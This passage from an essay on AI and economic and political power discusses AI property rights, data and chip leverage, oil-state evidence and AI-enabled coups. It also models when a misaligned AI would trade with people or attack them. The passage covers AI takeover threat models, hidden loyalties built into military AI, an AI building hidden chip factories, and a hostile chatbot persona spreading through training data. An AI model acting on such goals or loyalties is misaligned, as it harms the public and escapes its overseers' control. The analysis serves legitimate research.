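All this assumes that the other side is human. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi collects objections from people who think Trammell and Patel have assumed away the main danger. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares showing a superintelligent AI a property title to waving a claim of ownership written in crayon at the sea. Zvi adds that if AI systems could own property, the best investors among them would end up with nearly all of it, even without stealing.

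Guive Assadi is more optimistic. In Filan's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he discusses why AI systems that hold property might leave people's property alone, for fear that their own could be taken next. This would work best if AI systems were unsure which of them might become obsolete. Zvi replies that AI systems could agree to seize human property and respect each other's, as dominant groups have often done to rich but powerless minorities. Because people and AI systems are easy to tell apart, a rule that protects the property of both is harder to sustain.

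Owners would be safer if they could retaliate against seizure without a court's help, which ordinary shareholders cannot do. Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a piece of valuable equipment and a switch that shuts it down or destroys it, so that people could turn off capital as strikers now withhold labour. They present this as an extreme case and acknowledge that badly designed switches on critical infrastructure would be very dangerous.

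### Suppliers of data

AI companies have trained their models on the work of writers, artists, programmers and researchers, most of whom had no chance to negotiate. Data leverage is people's ability to influence such a company by withholding or changing the information they supply, but one person has very little of it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) traces this weak bargaining position to the economics of information. Information can be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Copyright, secrecy and the effort of extracting useful information from documents have kept the price up. AI removes much of that effort, and it can use the facts in an article without copying the protected wording.

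They propose that information producers bargain together through organisations they trust. A guild of journalists, for example, could negotiate payment, limits on how a company uses its members' work, and reports on what the company has done with it. Competitors who agree on a price can violate antitrust law, so they ask governments to make clear that such joint ventures are legal. They also call for better methods of estimating how much a dataset improves a model, because neither side can price the data without those estimates.

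Suppose 1,000 newspapers cover much the same events. An AI company would lose 0.01 units of value without access to any one of them, because the others carry most of what it printed, but it would lose 30 without access to all of them. The newspapers could get at most 10 in total by bargaining separately and up to 30 by bargaining together, but nearly all of them would have to join. If 100 stayed out and sold their archives, the company might lose only 3 by refusing to deal with the other 900.

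Developers can also get around a coalition by using data that people don't supply. They can train a model on synthetic data, which AI models generate, or have it practice on tasks with checkable answers. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times while software tests each attempt and rewards the ones that work, so nobody has to write out a solution. In the newspaper example, if such methods reduced the cost of losing every paper from 30 to 10, the coalition could ask for at most 10. Vincent and colleagues also note that labs try to train on the output of rivals' leading models, so information sold to one company can reach others that never paid for it.

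Data leverage should last longest where an answer depends on something that happened in the world. A model cannot learn from practice what a city council decided last night or how a new drug affected a patient. But this leverage applies only to new information, because companies have already copied the old information.

Robot developers are short of recordings of physical work, so an electrician could charge a good price for recordings of hers now, but developers might use them to build the machine that replaces her. She and her colleagues would do better to bargain for continuing payments than for a single fee. Even then, the deal would bind only a company that feared a lawsuit, and a misaligned system could copy any recordings it found without paying for them.

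### Chips and computing

Chips are harder to copy than text, so whoever controls them can withhold them. But controlling something essential gives little leverage if somebody else sells it too. Suppose an input is worth 100 to a buyer who would have nothing without it. Two suppliers can each provide all the buyer needs, and each has a fallback worth 10 if it doesn't sell. If one asks for 60, the other can ask for 59 and win the sale, and so on until the price reaches 10 and the buyer keeps 90. This is why identical suppliers end up with only their fallbacks in Mohseni's model.

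| Who can supply the input | Price if it is worth 100 | Price if it is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier with a fallback of 10 | 55 | 505 |
| Two rivals, each with a fallback of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two rivals with fallbacks of 10 and 30 | At most 30 | At most 30 |
| Two suppliers with fallbacks of 10 who bargain together | 55 | 505 |

The prices of 55 and 505 split the gain equally. An input that a buyer needs and can get from only one source is a chokepoint. An input with two rival suppliers can also be a chokepoint if neither can make enough to serve the buyer alone, so a general shortage of chips gives every chipmaker some leverage. But high prices encourage buyers to end the chokepoint. In the example, a buyer facing a price of 55 would spend up to 45 to set up a second supplier, which would lower the price to 10.

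In 2026 the United States used a chokepoint of this kind against Chinese AI companies, which had been renting advanced chips in overseas data centres because they couldn't import them. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. But Chinese companies are also building up the second supplier. TechNode reported that DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's chips already handle substantial traffic for one of its models.

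This rule gives leverage to the US government, which decides who gets a licence. American AI companies may benefit from weaker competition, while American chipmakers lose sales. An insurance clerk in Ohio whose employer plans to replace her with software gains no bargaining power. She could even lose as a customer if fewer competing models raised prices. To benefit as a worker, she would need her government to use its power over computing on her behalf, for instance by attaching conditions to the chips that American companies buy.

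Mohseni computes a case in which 5% of people control what an AI depends on. Even if the AI cares nothing for people, this group stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI could produce about 92% of its output without them. For everyone else to stay above their baseline, the AI must care a great deal about human welfare by the time that share reaches half. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes, rather than shows, that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. This assumption is plausible for people who compete with one another to sell the same thing.

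When the danger is a misaligned AI system, control of computing can help even people who don't share that control. If a government denied such a system the chips it needed to grow, everyone the system threatened would be safer, including people in other countries. But whoever controls the supply of computing can keep any licence fees or share of profits they get from it.

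## Would governments still answer to people whose work they do not need?

People who could no longer earn a wage might still live well if governments taxed the owners of AI and protected everyone else's property. Governments already do a good deal for ordinary people, but partly because they need those people's work. Workers produce most of the income that states tax, officials carry out the state's decisions, and soldiers defend the state. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that this reliance helped make states more responsive. A state that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed willing soldiers had a reason to extend political rights.

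Suppose schooling costs a government $10 per person and raises what each person produces by $40. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $12, so schools pay for themselves even if ministers don't care about children's welfare. If machines did most of the work and schooling raised each person's output by only $10, the government would get back $3 and lose $7. It would no longer have a financial reason to run schools, though it might still run them because voters wanted them.

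Governments would also lose less money by ignoring unrest. Suppose people produce all of a country's output, and the government collects $60 billion in tax and could save $15 billion by cutting services. If the cuts made a third of workers strike, and output fell by a third, the government would lose $20 billion in revenue, so it would keep the services. If automation left people producing only a tenth of output, the same strike would cost the government $2 billion, and it would still save $13 billion by making the cuts.

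### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever seized power or disobeyed an order. People now keep institutions working for them partly through explicit control, meaning deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. The rest comes from what the paper calls implicit alignment, meaning that institutions serve people because they depend on human work and decisions. Nobody has to plan this. Shops stock coffee because people with wages buy it, and a tax office runs smoothly because most people pay without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit alignment may matter more than votes, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

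A company that people refuse to work for on moral grounds could staff itself with AI, and a strike would do less damage. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for machines. Kulveit and colleagues add that expectations could speed up automation. If students stop training for work they expect machines to take, and firms stop teaching it, people become worse at the work and employers have more reason to automate it. People might stay rich through shares or welfare payments even as AI systems made more and more of the decisions about what to produce.

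Culture has also depended on people, because an idea needed human followers to survive. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which somewhat limited the harm it could do. That limit would disappear if AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated. Kulveit and colleagues describe a small early example of machines helping a pattern of behaviour spread. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of instructions could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The character did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

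A decline in people's ability to organise would be a more serious cultural loss. Strikers and protesters have to find out that others share their grievance and will act on it. That would be harder if most people got their news and advice from AI systems controlled by the company or government they wanted to oppose.

Kulveit and colleagues look at taxes, law and the security forces. Taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on wages. AI systems could draft legislation, interpret it and advise politicians on what to pass, until ordinary people needed an AI to tell them what the law required. Elections could continue, but the politicians whom voters chose would decide less.

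Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state may not be able to correct a bad economy, or a healthy culture a bad state, because influence works in both directions. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape policy and public attitudes, and companies that gain from replacing workers could do the same. Even a successful correction can move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs, they have money but depend on the government, which gains economic leverage over them. A government with new powers to protect culture from AI could use those powers against its critics.

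At first, the owners and officials who use AI would gain. They could lose control too if they delegated so much that they no longer understood what their systems were doing. People would then be facing AI systems instead of other people, and no one could identify the moment when power had changed hands.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. He finds it implausible that society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition, given how people have responded to technology before. He expects opposition to start early, because people act on what they believe is coming. Just as a sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to, fear of AI could cause a political upheaval before AI had replaced many workers.

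Jedlička is right that the decline isn't automatic, and acting early, as he suggests, would help because people would still have leverage. But expectations can also weaken people, as the students who give up on training show. He identifies ways resistance could change the outcome but doesn't show that it would succeed. Resistance would have to overcome the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A country that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind countries that had replaced theirs.

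### The comparison with oil states

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their money from something other than their people's work, usually oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that AI will give every government similar incentives. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason, and governments would stop investing in people. This would also undermine the hope that people will keep jobs where customers prefer a human. Parents may well want a human teacher, for example, but a government that no longer invests in people may not want to pay for the school.

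Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI raised company taxes to a similar share of revenue in other countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

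Researchers have long studied the claim that oil is bad for democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He rated each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and tested whether a country's reliance on oil exports predicted its rating five years later, controlling for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier rating. He estimated that reliance on oil at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 lowered a country's rating by about 1.5 points.

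Ross also tested whether taxation helps explain oil's effect. More democratic governments raised more of their revenue from taxes on people and companies, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. That supports the idea that taxpayers demand a say. But Ross's measure combines personal and company taxes, so it can't show what happens when a government gets most of its revenue from taxing a few very profitable companies, which is the case Drago and Laine worry about.

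Oil did less damage to democracy in richer countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that begins exporting $10 billion of oil a year. He calculated that its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points within five years if its initial income was $800 per person, and by 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Such comparisons may mislead because Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, instead followed countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and found no evidence that they became less democratic as their oil income grew. In Ross's own study, the effect of oil had stopped being statistically significant when he controlled for fixed differences between countries.

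Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments across the developing world nationalised their oil industries. Until then, a handful of foreign companies had kept most of the profits, so oil hadn't made rulers rich.

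If they are right, the effect of AI on a government will depend on who collects the profits. A country whose citizens rent AI from foreign companies might resemble an oil producer of the 1950s, with the money going abroad. Its government wouldn't have a new income to make it independent of its people. But while those oil producers could still tax farmers and factory workers, a government under full automation would have little to tax at home, and might answer mainly to the foreign companies.

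Researchers still disagree about the resource curse. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America, including Mexico, became democracies, as did Indonesia, and Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped some new democracies last. They also point out that the studies supporting the curse use so many different definitions and methods that together they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

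The best recent evidence for a resource curse comes from countries where oil ran down. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 producers before and after their output peaked. Their democracy scores showed no unusual trend in the ten years before the peak, but fifteen years after it they were about 9 percentage points higher than the general trend would predict. Government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of national income within ten years of the peak, and protests for democracy became more common. Some other event could explain these changes, but it would have had to coincide with the peaks in many countries at different times.

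### What oil money did to people's lives

Losing political influence did not always make people poor. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on two dictatorships that each had oil wealth of about $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

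Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat built welfare states, while those who didn't mostly enriched themselves. People in Oman therefore had some leverage because they could revolt, even though the state didn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones. They also note that a ruler who buys people off can return to repression later.

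Brock Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950. On average, incomes and education rose and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions weakened. AI could likewise leave people better off than before but with less say over what happens next.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen, and its democracy is as strong as any. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. This seems to matter elsewhere too. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, took 12 countries in which oil discoveries had peaked and compared each with a weighted blend of similar countries that had had no such peak. Most became less democratic than their comparison, by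 8% on average, but those that were already highly democratic, such as India and Colombia, didn't. (This is compatible with the later finding that democracy improves once production peaks, because a country usually pumps the most oil long after it has found most of it.)

Oil has mostly helped existing autocrats stay in power, and there is little sign of it turning an established democracy into a dictatorship. This is encouraging for rich democracies, where AI companies are likely to pay much of the tax. But Norway still raises about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, so its government needs people to work, and even Saudi Arabia needs human soldiers, police and clerks. No oil state has been able to do without people altogether, so the evidence from oil doesn't show how a government would act if it could. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace officials and soldiers as well as taxpayers.

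### Soldiers who can refuse

A state that stopped needing taxpayers would still need people to enforce its will. Drago and Laine cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on how weapons affected this need in the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford the bronze weapons and chariots that let it dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. Mass infantry replaced chariots, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

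Modern states that conscripted large armies often gave soldiers the vote. Britain extended the vote to all men over 21 in February 1918, during a war for which it had conscripted millions, and let men who had served vote from 19. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. But military need can't be the whole explanation. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it did not need them as soldiers, and in many countries campaigners won rights by persuasion and protest.

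Soldiers' ability to refuse orders also protects the public. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, a government can't treat people too badly if it recruits its soldiers from among them, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite units wouldn't storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing two years earlier, a general had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government found other commanders, and their troops killed hundreds of people or more. Like a striking worker, a soldier who refuses orders has little leverage if someone else will do the job.

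The protection gets weaker as a plan needs fewer people. Suppose a coup fails if any one of $n$ commanders refuses, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is

$$0.9^n$$

which is 12% for twenty commanders and 81% for two. Real commanders watch one another, so refusals can spread quickly or not start at all, but someone planning a coup would still prefer to need two people rather than twenty.

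*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators now rely on other people to stay in power. AI could reduce the number of people they need close to zero. The paper considers systems that are better than the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. It argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to stage a coup with such systems, and that this could happen even in an established democracy. A leader could replace the people he relies on with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could also build a hidden loyalty into systems that a government then installed throughout its army, or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gain power step by step.

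Elections also depend on officials and guards, because a president who loses and won't leave needs them to keep carrying out his orders and protecting him. If machines did both jobs and obeyed him, he could stay in power despite losing. Control over armed AI therefore matters more than control over most other AI in government, because votes are the leverage people would most need after losing their economic leverage.

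Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to their most capable models. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could subvert all of them at once. Developers could also train military systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the check that human soldiers provide. But the people who train an AI, unlike a soldier's commanders, decide what it refuses, and they might be able to change that overnight.

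All of this concerns AI that follows someone's instructions. A ruler who replaced soldiers with a misaligned system would still depend on something that might refuse his orders. That wouldn't help the public, because soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd often do so out of sympathy for it, while a misaligned system might refuse for reasons unrelated to the crowd's welfare.

### Would rights and welfare last without leverage?

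People may keep their rights for reasons other than leverage. Leicht compares three views of what full automation would do to existing institutions. On the "thin veneer" view, governments and owners conceded democracy and welfare only because people could strike or revolt, and would withdraw them once people no longer could.

The opposite view, which Leicht calls "deep utopia", is that people want to look after one another and will do more of it as they get richer. He associates it with Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *Life after work*, Mechanize accepts that people who own almost nothing could be in danger, but considers the risk small in rich democracies. Countries have spent a growing share of their income on welfare as they have become richer, and Mechanize expects this to continue when full automation makes them far richer.

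Welfare spending did grow, but the growth alone doesn't show which view is right. Workers also gained the vote, formed unions and served in mass armies in the same period, so either generosity or leverage could explain it. As one piece of evidence for generosity, Leicht finds that welfare kept growing even after armies became smaller and more technical, which weakened the threat of popular violence.

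Mechanize's view is also more plausible if AI makes a decent life very cheap to provide, but Leicht is sceptical that it will. A coal miner's living standard from 1900 should cost little today, but nobody can buy it, because the housing, food and services on sale have changed and become more expensive.

Leicht himself favours the "thick veneer" view, that institutions would survive for some time after people lose their leverage because laws and habits change slowly. But he thinks welfare depends on a sense of shared risk. Most taxpayers have jobs they could lose, and can imagine needing help. Under full automation, a few owners would pay for everyone else without ever having been in their position or expecting to be. Over the years they might come to resent the expense and cut it, and people would have no leverage to restore their welfare.

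Most pensioners no longer work, yet rich countries spend more on them than on almost any other group. They look like a strong counterexample to the idea that governments answer to people because they need their work. But pensioners vote in large numbers, so they have kept the explicit control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They can also say that they earned their pensions, and workers support the system because they expect to grow old. People who had never worked would have only their votes, because they could not say they had earned their support, and the owners paying for it would never need it themselves.

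Disabled people who cannot work are a better test, since they are a smaller group with less influence at elections, and many have never had labor to withhold. In 1977, disabled protesters occupied a federal office in San Francisco for more than three weeks, and the US government signed rules against discrimination that it had been delaying. The protesters had almost no economic leverage, but the public sympathized with them and officials were reluctant to remove them by force. Workers also have a reason to support disabled people, because they know an accident could disable them too.

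Sympathy can fail, however. In 1940 and 1941, the Nazi government murdered about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers and justified the killings partly by the cost of their care. It stopped the gassings after relatives and clergy protested, though doctors went on killing patients by other means. The victims had no leverage. Their limited protection came from people whose support the government wanted during the war, and a government that needed nobody's support would have had less reason to stop the gassings.

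The recipients of US foreign aid had even less to bargain with. They couldn't vote in American elections and paid no American taxes, yet the US Agency for International Development supported health and food programmes for over sixty years. In 2025 the government shut the agency down, after cancelling 83% of its programmes by the secretary of state's count. All foreign aid took only about 1% of the federal budget, and supporters could point to large benefits. Leicht concludes that a low cost isn't enough to protect a programme. This weakens the argument that owners will always pay for everyone else because the cost will be trivial.

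The aid cuts fit the thick veneer well, because the support lasted for decades and then ended quickly. But American taxpayers never saw foreigners as part of their community, and some aid was given to win Cold War allies, so the recipients' governments once had something to offer in return. Fellow citizens would be harder to abandon because they have votes and relatives among the rich.

The thin veneer view fits the evidence worst of the three, because it can't easily explain why support for disabled people has lasted. The other two are harder to choose between, because every group that has kept support without economic leverage has lived in a society whose government needed most of its people. Leicht's claim that the change would be irreversible is the most speculative part of his view, and also the most important, because a mistake that people can correct is much less dangerous. The oil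 producers became more democratic when their oil began to run out and their governments lost the income that had let them ignore their citizens. Drago and Laine point out that AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out, which gives Leicht's claim some support.

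## Would trade keep a far more capable AI on good terms with people?

An AI system that pursued its own goals would not face elections or have relatives among the people it dealt with. It would treat people well only if it gained by doing so, feared what they could do to it, or cared what happened to them. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it would care, so several writers hope that trade would keep it on good terms with people. If people and AI systems each supplied something the other wanted, neither would have much reason to destroy the other.

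### Property and contracts for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein make the fullest case for trade. They start with the conflict between a misaligned AI system and an owner who can delete it. In their model, each side can either attack, by trying to permanently disable the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own plans.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
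| AI ignores | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore always better for the AI, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

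A contract between the two sides wouldn't prevent a fight, because nobody would be left to sue the winner. The threat of punishment would add little deterrence, because the system already expects to be deleted.

A right not to be deleted helps only in some cases. Suppose the law stops people from deleting an obedient AI, so they put it to work instead, and this moves 1,500 of their 5,000 to the AI. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people prefer their remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful attack were worth only 3,999 to people, no such arrangement would be possible, because they would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. That would leave them with at most 2,999, less than they would get by leaving it alone. People also lose something for as long as they honour the right, so an AI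 would have good reason to expect them to repeal it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, a contract small enough for a court to enforce. In their example, each trade earns each side 3, which is tiny compared with 5,000, but they can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, and an attack would end any further gains.

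Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of trade between countries have similar findings. But an AI that was overtaking people would be a rising power, and Salib and Goldstein list the First World War among wars that fear of a rising power may have caused, even though Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914.

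### How long would trade be worth more than an attack?

The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that the AI values a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades, but that is true only of a very patient AI. If each trade is worth a fraction $d$ of the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth

$$3 + 3d + 3d^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-d}$$

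which is more than 5,000 only if $d$ is above 0.9994. An AI that discounted the future by more than 0.06% per trade would do better to attack, however long the trading could last. With one trade a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year.

The risk of being shut down has the same effect as impatience. An AI with a 0.06% chance of deletion each day could expect to survive about four and a half years, which is longer than most AI models have stayed in service. The payoffs are invented, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they suggest that the right to trade would do little to keep the peace unless the AI also expected to survive long enough to use it.

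An AI that could foresee the end of trade would be even more dangerous. Suppose it expected to stop needing people after another thousand trades. Those trades would be worth 3,000 to it in total, and a successful attack would be worth 5,000, so it would have reason to attack while people were still useful. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds, but an AI that was close to running its own power stations and chip factories might be able to estimate roughly how many rounds remained.

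Even when trade is worth more than an attack, fear can prevent it, because each side should trade if it expects the other to trade but strike first if it expects to be attacked. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant these rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to be dangerous. People would be giving up AI work they could have taken for free, which would be a sign that they meant to keep their word.

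The rights could backfire if a system used its earnings to become so strong that it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their affairs private, and would forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. They would also use fines, which could deter a system that has money to lose, and would set them according to how much an offence had helped the system gain power, since the offence might not have done any harm yet.

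Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems roughly as powerful as humans, within a wide margin. They exclude any AI that could reliably overpower humanity, because it may "simply not need anything from humans". Like Noah Smith, they expect comparative advantage to keep people worth hiring for a long time, unless AI runs short of energy. Their proposal is meant for a period when humans and AI can still help and hurt each other.

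### Living under a shared law

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people could do well even with nothing left to sell. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree brings savings instead of skills, so she mostly needs a country that respects her property. He thinks that if the robots used the same law with people as among themselves, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world.

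Retirees abroad have two protections that people living among robots would lack. The locals expect to grow old themselves, and a retiree's own government can retaliate if the locals take her savings. Mohseni replies to Hanson that a law can protect people after they lose their leverage only if someone enforces it. If the enforcer is an AI system, people depend on how much it cares about them. If the law is instead a constraint built into every system, it is a form of alignment.

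His reply leaves out Assadi's suggestion that AI systems might respect human property for fear of losing their own. That fear would protect people even if no one cared about them.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, is hopeful for a different reason. He expects misaligned systems to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and buy what they want, because working within existing institutions would serve them better than a revolt. According to Mohseni, Barnett also argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Both Barnett and Hanson rely on the AI finding it worthwhile to leave people with enough, and Mohseni's model can be used to work out when it would.

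### When both sides can gain

The model, which Mohseni published in November 2026, has one unit of resources. People get a share $x$ and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx}$$

where $s$ is how productive resources are in their hands. Each addition to their share helps them less than the one before. Before AI, people had everything and $s$ was 1, so their payoff was $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. This is their pre-AI baseline. Suppose AI technology raises $s$ to 4. People can now reach the same payoff with a quarter of the resources, so the share they need to match their baseline, $x_h$, is 0.25.

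The AI's output depends on whether people are working:

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x \geq \bar{x} \\ \theta\kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x < \bar{x} \end{cases}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the AI's capability, or how much it produces from a unit of resources. $\bar{x}$ is the share that keeps people's labour, institutions and infrastructure going, set to 0.1 in this example. $\theta$ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without people, which ranges from 0 if it produces nothing without them to 1 if they add nothing.

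Take an AI that doesn't care about people at all. With every resource and no human help, it produces $\theta\kappa$. With people working, it produces $\kappa(1-x)$, which is more only if their share is below $1-\theta$. People are better off than before AI only if their share is above $x_h$, and they can work only if it is at least $\bar{x}$. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

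$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h)$$

which in this example means that $\theta$ must be below 0.75.

At $\theta = 0.6$, the AI would give up to 0.4 of the resources to keep people working, so any share for people between 0.25 and 0.4 benefits both. At $\theta = 0.8$, it would give up to only 0.2, and no share benefits both.

The two sides might still trade at $\theta = 0.8$, because comparative advantage makes people worth hiring, though not worth giving a quarter of the world's resources. If people got a share of 0.15, the AI would produce 85% of its maximum, compared with 80% on its own. People's payoff would be 0.45, well below the 0.63 they had before AI, but they would accept it if refusing would leave them with less. Salib and Goldstein could therefore be right that trade would keep the peace, and people could still end up worse off than before AI.

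Capability does not appear in the condition because the largest share an AI would offer people depends only on its independence. An AI that becomes ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with people and without them, so that share stays the same.

Biology has examples of both outcomes. Salib and Goldstein mention small fish that swim into predators' mouths and clean their teeth. The predators allow this because they benefit. Mohseni cites the microbe *Monocercomonoides*. Most complex cells rely on structures called mitochondria, but this microbe's ancestors lost theirs after acquiring a chemical pathway that made them unnecessary.

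### Leverage from the cost of conflict

People can also get better terms if they are able to hurt the AI when bargaining fails. Mohseni measures this ability by $\gamma$, the output the AI would lose as a fraction of the most it could produce. The AI's fallback drops from $\theta\kappa$ to $(\theta - \gamma)\kappa$, so it will accept any share for people up to $1 - \theta + \gamma$. While the AI still gains from people's work, they can do better than their baseline if

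$$\max(\bar{x}, x_h) < 1 - \theta + \gamma$$

and once $\theta$ reaches 1, $\bar{x}$ no longer matters and the condition is simply $x_h < \gamma$. The table gives the limit on the share the AI would concede. People need more than 0.25.

| AI's independence, $\theta$ | No cost of conflict | $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

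At full independence, people would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what the AI could produce. Mohseni expects this to become harder as AI improves. If people can destroy 30 units of output, $\gamma$ falls from 0.3 to 0.03 as the AI's potential output grows from 100 units to 1,000.

That is true of a threat with a fixed size, but some threats grow as the AI becomes more productive. Cutting the power to half of its chips would halve its output, however productive the chips became. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt an AI far more than it hurt people. Such a threat could keep $\gamma$ high for a long time, but it would also give the AI a strong reason to build hidden chip factories.

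### Who gets the gain?

People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. The outcome depends on each side's bargaining power in the narrow sense, such as its patience, and on $\delta$, the fraction of their baseline that people would lose if bargaining failed.

With $\theta = 0.6$ again, suppose the AI would lose nothing from conflict. If people would lose a fifth of their baseline when bargaining failed, Nash's rule with equal weights gives them a share of about 0.28, and they are better off than before AI. If they would lose half, they get about 0.23 and are slightly worse off than before AI, even though the two sides are equally good at bargaining. If the AI also had all the bargaining power, it would give them a share of 0.1, just enough to keep them working. Their payoff would be 0.33, about half their baseline, while the AI still relied on them for 40% of its productivity.

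Mohseni solved the model for over 16,000 combinations of values. In 62% of them, a deal that benefited both sides was possible even if the AI did not care about people, but people got such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. He also traced a path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all grow, as does the harm people would suffer in a conflict. On that path, a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until the AI has about 67% independence, but people fall below their baseline at about 34%. If people foresaw this, they might prefer to halt AI development while they still could, even if both sides lost out as a result.

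### How much would the AI have to care?

An AI that cared about people might leave them a good share without needing or fearing them. Mohseni gives the AI the payoff

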